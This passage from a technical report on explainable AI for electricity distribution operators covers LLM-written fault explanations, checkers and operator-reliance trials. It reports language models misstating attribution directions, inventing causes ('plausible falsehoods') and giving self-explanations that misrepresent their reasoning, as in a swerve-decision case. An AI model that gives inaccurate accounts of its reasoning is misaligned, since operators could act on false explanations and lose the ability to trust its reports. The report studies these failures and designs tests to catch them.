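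A few studies try to estimate effects directly. *Learning to Mitigate Post-Outage Load Surges* (2025) estimates how the share of customers with certain electrical equipment affects the surge in demand after an outage. It lists the conditions it holds fixed, including temperature, outage duration, the number of customers affected and the time of day. A critic can therefore point out a missing condition, which is impossible with a SHAP ranking alone.

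*Climate-resilient electric vehicle charging infrastructure for sustainable cities* (2026) tries to go beyond the "correlational limit of SHAP attribution" in a study of charger faults. It checks that records with and without each suspected cause cover similar conditions, and calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the result. For extreme heat, the hidden factor would need to make both heat exposure and a fault 1.23 times as likely. The study calls the effect fairly robust. That seems generous, because by the usual formula the figure corresponds to a fault risk only about 4% higher in extreme heat, which a modest difference in the chargers' age or location might produce.

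Effect estimates can also be unstable. Georgiades and Varnava re-estimated the effect of a re-employment bonus for one typical person using five different random seeds. The average was about twice their original estimate, and the standard deviation was nearly as large as the average.

Better fault records would help as much as better methods. *Quantifying the resilience benefits of undergrounding a circuit with utility data* (2026) estimates what a utility would gain by burying 80% of a circuit. Burying a line mainly prevents faults from wind and vegetation, so those are the outages the calculation should remove from the historical record. The data did not link outages to causes, so the study removed outages at random.

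## Checking explanations written by language models

An operator who sees "current in phase A: +0.13" still has to work out what the number means. Some developers therefore pass the attribution scores to a language model, which describes them in a few sentences that are easier to read. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, applied a standard readability formula and found that raw explanation outputs required about 22 years of schooling, compared with 13 for the most readable generated text. But the generated text can also include causes, directions and certainty that the scores don't contain.

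### A framework for energy systems

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, released in July 2026, describes a system of this kind. Its fault dataset has 12,001 records, each with three phase currents, three phase voltages and a label of "normal" or "fault". A neural network labelled 99% of the test records correctly. LIME and KernelSHAP both explain single records, and KernelSHAP also explains the network's overall behaviour.

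The software then compiles a summary containing the prediction, the most important inputs, the direction of each input's influence and two quality scores. A language model, which the paper does not name, follows a fixed prompt to turn this summary into five bullet points for non-technical readers. The prompt does not restrict the language model to the supplied scores, and it includes a request for "concerning patterns or biases", although a short list of scores contains little evidence of either.

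The two quality scores are

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x),\,\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))},\qquad \text{stability}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\mathbb E\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

where $\phi_0$ is the baseline, $\phi_i$ the SHAP score of input $i$, MSE the mean squared difference and $x'$ a slightly altered copy of the record. For fault detection, the paper reports a fidelity of 1.00 and a stability of 0.998. Both figures cover only the SHAP scores, and the paper reports no test of the sentences. Because the summary includes the two figures, an operator could read that an explanation is almost perfectly reliable when nobody has checked its text.

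The fidelity score is weak evidence even about SHAP, because it measures only whether the SHAP values add up to the prediction. Swapping the SHAP values of the phase A current and the phase C voltage would change neither the total nor the fidelity score.

The paper also describes one of its own explanations incorrectly. For a record that the network misclassified, the baseline is 0.445 and the six scores are −0.21, +0.11, −0.11, −0.10, −0.07 and −0.07. They sum to −0.45, which brings the output to about zero, so the network predicted no fault with near certainty. As this prediction was wrong, the record must have been a fault. Yet the paper says that the contributions seem to point to the fault class. A dispatcher who read only that sentence would think the network had come close to predicting the fault.

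### Attribution errors and text errors

An attribution error occurs when the scores misrepresent how the predictor works, for example when SHAP assigns a high score to an input that the model barely used. A text error occurs when the sentences misstate the scores, as in the misread record. Comparing the text with the scores can reveal only text errors. For example, the classifier that recognised sags by a meter's hiss had a map that highlighted the sag itself. The sentence "the model responded to the voltage drop in cycles 5 and 6" would match that map but be wrong about the classifier. The DSO should therefore test the attributions for faithfulness before it checks the wording.

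When a language model explains its own answer, there is no attribution table to check the explanation against. This was the case in the outage-risk study that prompted a language model for both a probability and a short reason.

### How often the text misreports the scores

The best recent error rates come from outside the energy field. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, employment and education. Each model received the person's data and the three features with the largest SHAP scores.

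| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Small error rates per feature add up over a whole explanation. If errors were independent, about 4% of explanations with three directions would contain at least one wrong direction at the best model's error rate, and 64% at the worst model's.

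Most of these errors would be hard to notice. In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a "plausible falsehood". When all three scores were favourable, some models invented a reason, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". Something similar could happen with a fault alarm if the few inputs passed to the language model did not include those that raised the alarm.

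Accuracy roughly followed the price of the model, so stronger models will probably make fewer of these errors. But a DSO that keeps its grid data on its own computers may have to use a small model. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) audited a loan explanation written by a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Three of the four directions they could check were wrong, and the text omitted the loan amount, which had by far the largest score. A single case gives no error rate, but they had set the model to return the same text every time, so the same input would reproduce the same mistakes.

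### Automatic checkers

A program can find many errors in these explanations before an operator sees them. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) use a language model to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and a simple rule compares these with the SHAP table. The language model that wrote the text then uses a list of the errors to revise it. In the best set-up, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The starting texts were the worst of four runs, which left more room for improvement.

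When He and Martens added a component that suggested smoother wording, the order of the features became less accurate on four of the five datasets. Their check also counts a value as correct if the explanation leaves it out, so "many voltage dips" would pass whatever the number of dips.

Mermigkis and colleagues use a second language model to check the explanations. Without this check, between 59% and 78% of the texts were correct. The best checker judged 95% of texts correctly, but the paper gives two figures, 164 and 182, for how many of the 209 wrong texts it blocked. If it blocked 182, then 27 of the 740 texts it accepted (3.6%) were still wrong.

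A poor checker can be worse than none. One checker let through 200 of the same 209 wrong texts and still had an accuracy of 76%, because most texts were correct. Accepting every text would have given an accuracy of 78%. A DSO should therefore ask a supplier what share of wrong texts the checker blocks.

The checkers accepted at least 63 of 65 faulty texts after up to ten revisions, but each revision is another chance for a checker to miss an error. The researchers estimate about three minutes per explanation, which would take most of the four minutes a dispatcher has.

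### Language models explaining their own answers

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). In this study, a language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $a$ is the predictor's accuracy, the benefit is

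$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues also counted highly misleading explanations, those that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These made up about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one, GPT-5.2's answer was not to steer a car away from four men, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men with the four women in the other lane, its answer was to swerve.

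It is less clear that the gain comes from the model's access to its own reasoning. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer still gave the predictors about nine-tenths of the benefit, a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. The difference is some evidence against that claim, but it is small.

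The predictors were also language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 people. When they were given GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy in predicting the model's answers rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The accuracy of language models used as judges in the same study rose by 15 to 32 percentage points on average, though the two tests were not identical.

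Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can hide a lack of faithfulness, and cite studies in which people found explanations of wrong answers persuasive. The positive result is an average, so it is compatible with this warning. Mayne and colleagues themselves note that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. A dispatcher acts on one explanation at a time and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

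An engineer can still test a particular self-explanation. If the language model gives a storm forecast as its reason for predicting outages, the engineer can replace that forecast with a calm one and ask again several times. If the predicted probability hardly changes, the original prediction probably did not depend on the storm forecast.

### Checking a fault message

For text written from attribution scores, the DSO can check every statement:

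1. Split the text into claims that can be right or wrong separately.
2. Trace each claim about the model to a score, and each claim about the grid to a measurement.
3. Mark added causes, wrong directions and missing uncertainty.
4. Check whether the text mentions the input with the largest score, as Pratama and Tseng recommend.

In the following invented example, a model estimates the chance of a fault on feeder 7 within a week, and a language model writes this message for the planner:

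> The risk of a fault on feeder 7 this week is 18%, mainly because moisture has entered an ageing cable joint. Heavy rain and harmonic distortion have also raised the risk.

The model's average prediction is 4%, and the scores account for the other 14 percentage points. The last column gives the range of each score over five retrained versions of the model.

| Input | Feeder 7 | Usual value | Score | Range |
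|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage dips in the past week | 6 | 1 | +9 | +6 to +11 |
| Age of the oldest joint | 38 years | 22 years | +5 | +3 to +7 |
| Harmonic distortion | 3.1% | 2.9% | +2 | −2 to +5 |
| Rain in the past week | 60 mm | 15 mm | −3 | −5 to −1 |
| All other inputs | | | +1 | 0 to +2 |

The three sentences contain seven claims.

| Claim | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is 18% | The model's output | Correct as the model's estimate |
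| The joint is old | Asset records, 38 years | Correct |
| The joint is the main reason | Score of +5, against +9 for the dips | Wrong order |
| Moisture has entered the joint | None | Added cause |
| The rain was heavy | Rain gauge, 60 mm | Correct |
| The rain raised the risk | Score of −3 | Wrong direction |
| Harmonic distortion raised the risk | Score of +2, range −2 to +5 | Missing uncertainty |

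The message also leaves out the voltage dips, which have the largest score. An engineer could easily believe it, because moisture from rain getting into an old joint is a familiar explanation for cable failure. But no input measures moisture in the joint, and rain lowers this model's estimate. Rain could have that effect physically, since wet soil carries heat away from a buried cable. A planner who trusted the message would send a crew to test the joint for moisture, when the dip recordings should be examined first.

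The uncertainty range can come from retraining the model, as here, or from sampling network weights, as in the work of Chen and colleagues. If the system does not pass this range to the language model, the explanation cannot include it. The 18% is also uncertain for a separate reason, because the planner can read it as a real frequency only if someone has checked the prediction model's calibration.

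A corrected message might read:

> The model estimates an 18% chance of a fault on feeder 7 within a week, compared with an average of 4%. Six voltage dips raised the estimate most, followed by the age of the oldest joint, while rain lowered it. The effect of harmonic distortion is uncertain.

Software could produce this text by filling in a fixed template, without a language model. Pratama and Tseng recommend a template as the fallback whenever a generated text fails its checks. For a model with only six inputs, like the one in the July 2026 framework, starting with the template would be sensible.

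If the DSO uses a language model, a program can check directions, order and omissions in every message. Added causes are harder to detect automatically. A program that looks only for the names of inputs might accept "moisture has entered an ageing cable joint" because it mentions the joint's age. Van den Bulck and colleagues say such texts are meant to provide, among other things, cause-and-effect relationships, so the prompt should forbid causes that are not in the table. An engineer should also read a sample of messages. If 100 randomly chosen messages contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

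The DSO should also test the language model with scores that contradict what engineers expect. For example, it can reverse the sign of the rain score in a copy of the table and generate the message again. If both messages say that rain raised the risk, the language model is not using the sign of the score.

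## Testing whether explanations improve operators' decisions

A planner can read a fault message that matches all the scores it is based on and still send the crew to the wrong joint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is useful if it helps people achieve their goals, such as making more accurate decisions. Scores computed by deleting part of a recording or comparing a map with a mask cannot establish this, because these tests do not involve anyone making a decision. A faithful map might leave an analyst's decision unchanged because it highlights a pattern that the analyst cannot interpret or had already noticed in the waveform.

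Asking operators whether they trust an explanation is not enough to show whether it improves their decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A dispatcher may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them. In Hong and Roth's experiment with GPT-4's explanations, people's confidence rose far more than their accuracy.

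### Right and wrong advice, followed or rejected

The outcome to measure is appropriate reliance, which depends on both the advice and what the operator does with it.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, which leads to over-reliance. Evaluators cannot detect this bias from how often operators agree with the model overall, because an operator who blindly follows a model that is right 90% of the time is also right 90% of the time.

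Suppose a model labels 100 recordings as "fault" or "no fault" and is right about 80. An analyst working alone is right about 70, of which the model gets 60 right and 10 wrong. After seeing the model's labels, the analyst corrects 15 of the 20 mistakes that the model had labelled correctly, but keeps only 4 of the 10 correct decisions that the model contradicted. The analyst's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, even though the analyst ends up agreeing with 16 of the model's 20 wrong labels.

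In 10 of those 16 cases, the analyst would have made the same mistake without the model. Many researchers therefore count only the cases where the person and the model disagreed at first:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{15}{20}=75\%,\qquad \text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{4}{10}=40\%$$

Relative AI reliance is the share of the analyst's mistakes that the analyst corrected after receiving right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct decisions that the analyst kept despite wrong advice. Low relative self-reliance is the warning sign for a DSO, because it means that wrong advice led the analyst to give up correct decisions, as happened six times here.

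### How correct a map has to be

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more correct. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them randomly wandering curves, each with an added peak or valley. A simulated AI put each curve in class A or B depending on whether it had a peak or a valley. A heat map marked where this feature was but not which it was, so participants had to look at the curve to predict the AI's choice. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

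The researchers varied correctness by shifting the highlight sideways, keeping its colours and general appearance the same. Each participant saw maps of only one level of correctness. Participants would get 50% of predictions right by guessing.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
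| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People with the 70% and 55% maps did little better than guessing, and none predicted more than 75% of the curves correctly. The comparison between the 100% and 85% maps was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from 14.8 percentage points worse to 1.7 better. Even perfect maps helped only some people. Of the 51 who had them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance.

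Participants' ratings were a poor guide to their performance. Among people with perfect maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% of those with the 70% maps and 37% of those with the 55% maps. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with performance when the maps were perfect, but in most cases almost not at all when they were not. A DSO would therefore learn least about its operators' performance from a satisfaction survey when its maps were bad.

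Because the highlight and the peak had the same width, these shares can be converted to the overlap measure used for occlusion maps. A share of 70% corresponds to an overlap of 0.54, and 55% to 0.38. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, occlusion maps scored 0.30 for sags and 0.15 for interruptions, but 0.75 for swells. People might therefore learn little from the maps for sags and interruptions. The comparison is rough because an engineer knows what a sag looks like, whereas the participants had no such knowledge.

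The simulated AI was also never wrong, so the experiment did not test whether people reject wrong advice. For the same reason, a map that matched the AI's reasoning always matched the real peak or valley, so the results cannot separate the effect of faithfulness from that of physical agreement. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the two separately. They also had no group without a map, so it is unclear whether a bad map is worse than none.

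### When explanations help people reject wrong advice

Experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which people believed plausible written explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. Baer and colleagues cite a study in which misleading explanations made people, particularly non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds with an AI's help.

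An average improvement can hide a failure to catch mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper interprets the overall result as supporting the idea that explanations increase appropriate reliance, but cautions against concluding that they helped people tell correct advice from wrong. Explanations that simply made people more likely to agree would also improve the overall result whenever most of the advice was correct.

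Other experiments are more encouraging. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question the AI if a visual explanation contradicted a written one, but two misleading explanations could reinforce each other. When a language model describes an attribution map, both explanations come from the same scores. They will usually agree even if the scores are unfaithful, and an operator could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

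In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) asked people to judge factual claims and an AI's verdicts on them, and let them open the underlying evidence. Participants used the evidence less often when they had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People are therefore least likely to check a false explanation when it is convincing.

These results suggest that an explanation helps if some part of it looks wrong when the prediction is wrong, and if the reader can notice this with less effort than solving the case again. For example, an analyst at Alliander who sees a ratio $I_0/I_1$ close to 1 has an immediate reason to doubt the label "two-phase". A map that highlights the largest spike in a recording gives no such reason. The conclusion is an inference from experiments on quite different tasks, but the review by Raees and Papangelis is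 consistent with it. Methods that made people think harder or gave them a second opinion improved reliance, while feature-based explanations, such as SHAP, had no effect. The review also reports that people are less likely to over-rely when a correct answer is worth the effort of checking. Dispatchers have a lot to lose, so they may over-rely less, although deadlines make checking harder.

### Evidence from control rooms

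No published trial appears to have tested whether explanations improve distribution operators' decisions on live or recorded faults. The nearest evidence comes from a transmission company and a simulated chemical plant.

TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, uses a tool called GridOptions to help its control-room operators prevent overloaded lines. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which suggests ways to reconnect nine substations on the 110 kV grid. For each plan, operators see the highest line loading expected in every hour of the next day, both in normal operation and after the failure of any one component. They also see how many substations they would have to switch. The developers could have generated new plans every day, but operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. Partly for this reason, TenneT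 uses a fixed shortlist and updates it about once a month after evaluating new plans with the operators.

The plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%, which is a measure of their quality, but Viebahn and colleagues report no measurements of operators' decisions. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that GridOptions reduces over-reliance and under-reliance by giving evidence for and against several options. They do not test this, and Viebahn is an author of both papers. NESO, Great Britain's system operator, reports that similar tools are partly in use at 13 transmission companies, with savings of up to $100 million. Savings are also weak evidence about how operators handle wrong advice.

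Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts. The operators compared GridOptions' suggestions with their own judgement, and cross-checked several systems before deciding because they were responsible for the outcome. Under pressure, they concentrated on the immediate problem. In one incident, a line's loading rose to 120% although the forecast had shown no congestion. The operator first isolated part of the grid to relieve the line, and later found that a plant with a declared output of zero was producing 70 MW. Because the operator found the bad input only after the first decision, a trial without a deadline could overstate how often operators catch such errors before deciding.

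Even a successful trial of GridOptions would be limited evidence that attribution maps improve operators' decisions. GridOptions shows loadings calculated by the simulator that operators normally use, so they can check a plan directly. They cannot check an attribution by running a grid simulation, because an attribution describes a model's internal behaviour.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled comparison in which 47 people operated a simulated formaldehyde plant through three equipment failures, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. One group had alarms and written procedures on screen. The other group also had a panel showing the likely cause of the failure and the recommended steps, sometimes with an exact control setting.

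The group with AI reacted and recovered faster and followed the prescribed settings more closely, but the plant ended up in nearly the same state for both groups. The group without AI had better overall performance, but this is hard to interpret because Abbas and colleagues define overall performance once by recovery time, on which the AI group did better, and once by how correctly people stabilised the plant. The findings on situational awareness also conflict, with an increase reported in the abstract but lower scores for the AI group in the results section.

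The researchers also treated the recommended settings as optimal, so they did not test what people do with wrong advice. The panel showed the cause and the recommendation together, so the effect of the explanation alone is unknown.

### A trial with a distribution operator's own staff

A DSO could run the missing trial on past cases, without risk to customers. Suppose its fault analysts have two minutes to decide whether a recording justifies sending a crew. The DSO selects 72 recordings for which a crew's report or a second meter has established what happened, and divides them into four sets of 18. In each set, the model is right on 12 recordings and wrong on six, including both false alarms and missed faults.

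The analysts form four groups, and each group sees the sets under different conditions.

| Analysts | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and faithful map | Prediction and unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
| Group 2 | Set B | Set C | Set D | Set A |
| Group 3 | Set C | Set D | Set A | Set B |
| Group 4 | Set D | Set A | Set B | Set C |

Every set appears once under each condition, so an easy set cannot favour any one condition, and no analyst sees the same recording twice. The DSO should mix faithful and unfaithful maps. If all the unfaithful maps came in one block, an analyst who noticed a strange one might start to distrust the rest.

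The DSO makes an unfaithful map by moving the highlight to the most striking part of the recording that the model did not use. It then replaces that part with a realistic healthy wave and confirms that the prediction hardly changes. Replacing the part highlighted in the faithful map in the same way should change the prediction substantially. The two maps need highlights of the same size and colour, as in the experiment by Baer and colleagues. Recordings in which the model relied on the most striking feature are unsuitable, because the convincing map would also be the faithful one.

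*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) shows one way to present wrong advice. Its simulated AI made the best suggestion in five of eight trials, a weaker one in two and the worst in one. The researchers varied the order between participants and did not tell them how accurate the AI was or whether each decision was right. The DSO can do the same. However, an error rate of one in three may make analysts more suspicious than they are at work. If so, the DSO's trial would compare the maps more reliably than it would predict the share of errors analysts catch in daily use.

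Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review ask people for a decision before showing them the advice, and again afterwards. The DSO would need these first decisions to calculate each analyst's relative self-reliance. But having to decide first could encourage analysts to think independently, which they might not do under a normal deadline. The condition without AI avoids this problem because it shows how often analysts, as a group, are right about the same recordings without advice.

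Participants should be the people who will use the system. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, who might be easier to mislead than fault analysts but would also have fewer habits from using other software.

The main result for each condition is the share of right predictions that analysts follow minus the share of wrong ones they follow. An analyst who follows everything or rejects everything scores zero. If the faithful map raises this difference over the prediction alone, it helps analysts tell right predictions from wrong ones. If both maps make analysts follow right and wrong predictions more often by the same amount, they only make the model more persuasive.

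A trial lasting one or two days cannot detect a gradual loss of skill. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) at the French transmission operator RTE named over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment in which incorrect explanations left people worse at doing the task on their own afterwards. After analysts have used the system for six months, the DSO could test them on new recordings without AI and compare the results with their original scores. It should also tell them after the trial which maps were false, so that they do not apply wrong lessons at work.

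### How many judgements the trial needs

Suppose analysts reject 50% of wrong predictions when they see only the prediction, and the DSO wants to be able to detect a rise to 70% with the faithful map. It accepts a 5% risk of a false finding in a two-sided test, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The number of independent judgements of wrong predictions needed in each condition is

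$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\times0.6\times0.4}+0.84\sqrt{0.5\times0.5+0.7\times0.3}\right)^2}{(0.7-0.5)^2}\approx 93$$

Here 0.6 is the average of the two rejection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error risks. Detecting a smaller improvement requires many more judgements. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the DSO would need about 390 per condition.

It could not obtain the 93 judgements from a single analyst. An analyst who distrusts all software might reject nearly every prediction, and the trial would then have measured one person's habit 93 times. If separate groups of people work under each condition and each person judges $m$ wrong predictions, the required number becomes

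$$n_{\text{total}}=93\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 for independent judgements to 1 for identical ones. The results of Baer and colleagues give a rough idea of its size. In the group with fully correct maps, people's scores had a standard deviation of 0.237, whereas chance alone would produce about 0.103 over 20 answers. This implies a $\rho$ of about 0.22, though the values for the other three groups are lower.

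With $\rho=0.22$ and six wrong predictions per person, the DSO would need 195 judgements, or 33 analysts, for each condition. Showing each analyst more recordings would reduce the number of analysts needed, but not below 21 per condition, because $93\times0.22\approx20.5$.

The rotating design needs fewer people because every analyst works under all four conditions. An analyst who tends to distrust predictions will reject more of them under every condition, so much of that tendency cancels out when the conditions are compared. The multiplier becomes $1+(m-1)\rho-m\eta$, where $\eta$ measures how alike one person's judgements are across conditions. If $\eta$ is half of $\rho$, the multiplier is 1.44, and the DSO needs 134 judgements per condition. That requires 23 analysts, or 24 to make the four groups equal in size.

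Baer and colleagues accounted for repeated judgements by combining each person's 20 test answers into one score, so they analysed 200 scores instead of 4,000 answers. They had planned for a standard deviation of 0.173, but scores varied more than this among people with fully correct maps, which probably contributed to the inconclusive comparison with the 85% maps. A DSO should therefore run a small pilot to estimate how much its own analysts' scores vary before choosing the size of the trial. If it has too few analysts, it could run the trial jointly with another DSO, using the same model and recordings.

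## Weighing the harm from convincing but false explanations and deciding on use

A trial with analysts can measure how often a convincing map leads them to accept a wrong prediction. Before the DSO allows a system into use, it also has to work out how such a mistake would affect the grid and what would stop those effects.

### Four paths from a false map to harm

The four cases below are invented, based on how DSOs work and how explanations go wrong. They illustrate what could happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does. An investigator could trace a real outage to a misleading map only if the DSO had kept a copy of what the dispatcher saw.

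In the first case, a fault has cut off 1,200 customers, and a fault-location model names section 7 of the feeder. The fault is in section 12. The model relied on the feeder's load at the time, because most past faults under a similar load happened in section 7. The map instead highlights slightly low voltages around section 7, which is what a dispatcher expects near a fault, so the dispatcher sends the crew there without looking further. The crew tests the cable, finds it healthy and moves on, and the customers wait 40 minutes longer:

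$$1{,}200\times 40=48{,}000\ \text{customer-minutes}$$

For a DSO with a million customers, this adds about three seconds to the average customer's outage time for the year. An independent measurement could prevent it. Many cables have fault passage indicators, which record whether fault current flowed past them. If an indicator beyond section 7 has operated, the fault must be further out. This check is independent only if the model doesn't use the same indicators as inputs.

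The second case is more dangerous. The breaker on a feeder has opened, and a classifier labels the event a brief fault that has cleared, such as a branch touching a line and falling off. The classifier relied on the shape of the first cycle, but the map highlights the last cycles, where the voltage returns to normal. The recorder is at the substation, where the voltage recovers once the breaker disconnects the feeder, whether or not the fault remains. The dispatcher mistakes this recovery for proof that the fault has cleared and closes the breaker onto a damaged cable.

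A protection relay will normally detect the fault current and open the breaker again within a fraction of a second, regardless of what the map showed. By then, current has already flowed through the fault, and anyone standing beside the cable may be hurt. For a high-impedance fault, the relay may not operate at all. The switching procedure therefore has to prevent this mistake by requiring the dispatcher to confirm, before the breaker closes and whatever the model predicts, that nobody is working on the section and that a crew has patrolled the line or tested the cable.

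In the third case, a meter has a loose connection. Its reading on one phase drops by 15% several times an hour, while the voltage on the grid stays normal. The connection also adds a crackle to the recording, which the classifier learned to associate with sags, so it labels each event a sag. The map highlights the drop, exactly where the analyst can see one. A faithful map would have highlighted the crackle and given the analyst a reason to send a technician to the meter. Instead, the control room moves load to a neighbouring feeder that is already near its limit. If that feeder overloads, its relay will cut off more customers to protect the cable. A second meter on the same busbar (the conductor that feeds all the lines leaving a substation) would have prevented this, because a real sag appears on both meters.

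In the fourth case, the harm is wasted money rather than lost supply. A model rates 40 cable joints as likely to fail, and its explanation attributes the risk to their age. The model actually relied on the district, where ground movement is pulling the cables apart. A planner replaces all 40 joints at €5,000 each, and the faults continue. No relay or switching procedure can prevent this mistake. The planner could instead replace five joints first and have the old ones cut open. If age were the cause, perhaps half of the joints would show deterioration, and the chance of finding five sound ones would be only $0.5^5\approx 3\%$. Finding five sound joints would therefore give the planner good evidence against the explanation for €25,000, before spending the other €175,000.

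The DSO therefore has the least protection against the slowest mistake, and that is where the explanation needs the most testing. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on adversarial risks from AI.

### Separating the cost of the map from the value of the model

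A model can save time overall while its maps waste some of the saving. Suppose 100 faults like the one in the first case occur. Following a correct location saves 10 minutes, following a wrong one costs 40, and the model is right 85 times. A dispatcher who sees only the predictions rejects five of the 15 wrong locations and accepts all the others. The total saving is

$$85\times10-10\times40=450\ \text{minutes}$$

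With convincing maps, the dispatcher accepts all 15 wrong locations, and the saving falls to $850-600=250$ minutes. At 1,200 customers per fault, the maps reduce the saving by 240,000 customer-minutes. The DSO's annual figures would still show a saving of 300,000 customer-minutes, so the system would look like a success. Only a comparison between dispatchers who see the maps and dispatchers who don't would reveal the loss.

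If dispatchers accept everything, the break-even precision is 80%, because one wrong location cancels the benefit of four correct ones.

### An acceptance record

The DSO can set out its decision in an acceptance record of a page or two. The record should name the one decision that operators may base on the output.

A hypothetical classifier labels ten-cycle recordings from the busbars of 40 substations and shows an occlusion map with each label. Before testing, the DSO decides that, for each type of disturbance, at least 90% of labels must be right and at least 80% of maps must pass a replacement check.

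The check requires two extra runs of the classifier. In the first, software replaces the highlighted stretch with a healthy wave, which should at least halve the probability of the label. In the second, it keeps the highlighted stretch and replaces everything else, which should leave most of the probability in place. The highlighted stretch must be the same length as the disturbance, because otherwise a map that marked the whole recording would pass. The map in the earlier hissing meter example would fail both runs.

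The DSO tests the classifier on field recordings made after its training data, with these invented results:

| Label | Labels checked | Right labels | Maps that passed | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sag | 200 | 188 (94%) | 172 (86%) | Show label and map |
| Swell | 60 | 57 (95%) | 51 (85%) | Show label and map; test more recordings within six months |
| Interruption | 80 | 77 (96%) | 30 (38%) | Show label, withhold map |
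| Transient | 30 | 21 (70%) | 18 (60%) | Show neither |

With three errors in 60 swell labels, the true share of correct labels could be as low as 88% at 95% confidence. That is below the pass mark, so the record requires more recordings. The interruption labels are good, but most of their maps highlight healthy cycles, as often happens when occlusion uses a zero reference.

The rest of the record might read as follows.

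| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted decision | An analyst sorts past events by type and chooses which to examine more closely |
| Decisions not permitted | Operating any switch, judging whether a fault has cleared, or choosing equipment to replace |
| Withhold the map if | It fails the replacement check for this event, a second meter shows no disturbance, or the meter's model or firmware is not on the tested list |
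| Fallback | The analyst reads the waveform and applies the DSO's existing threshold rules |
| Log | The recording, label, probability, model version, meter firmware, map as shown or reason for withholding it, the analyst's decision, and what a crew later found |
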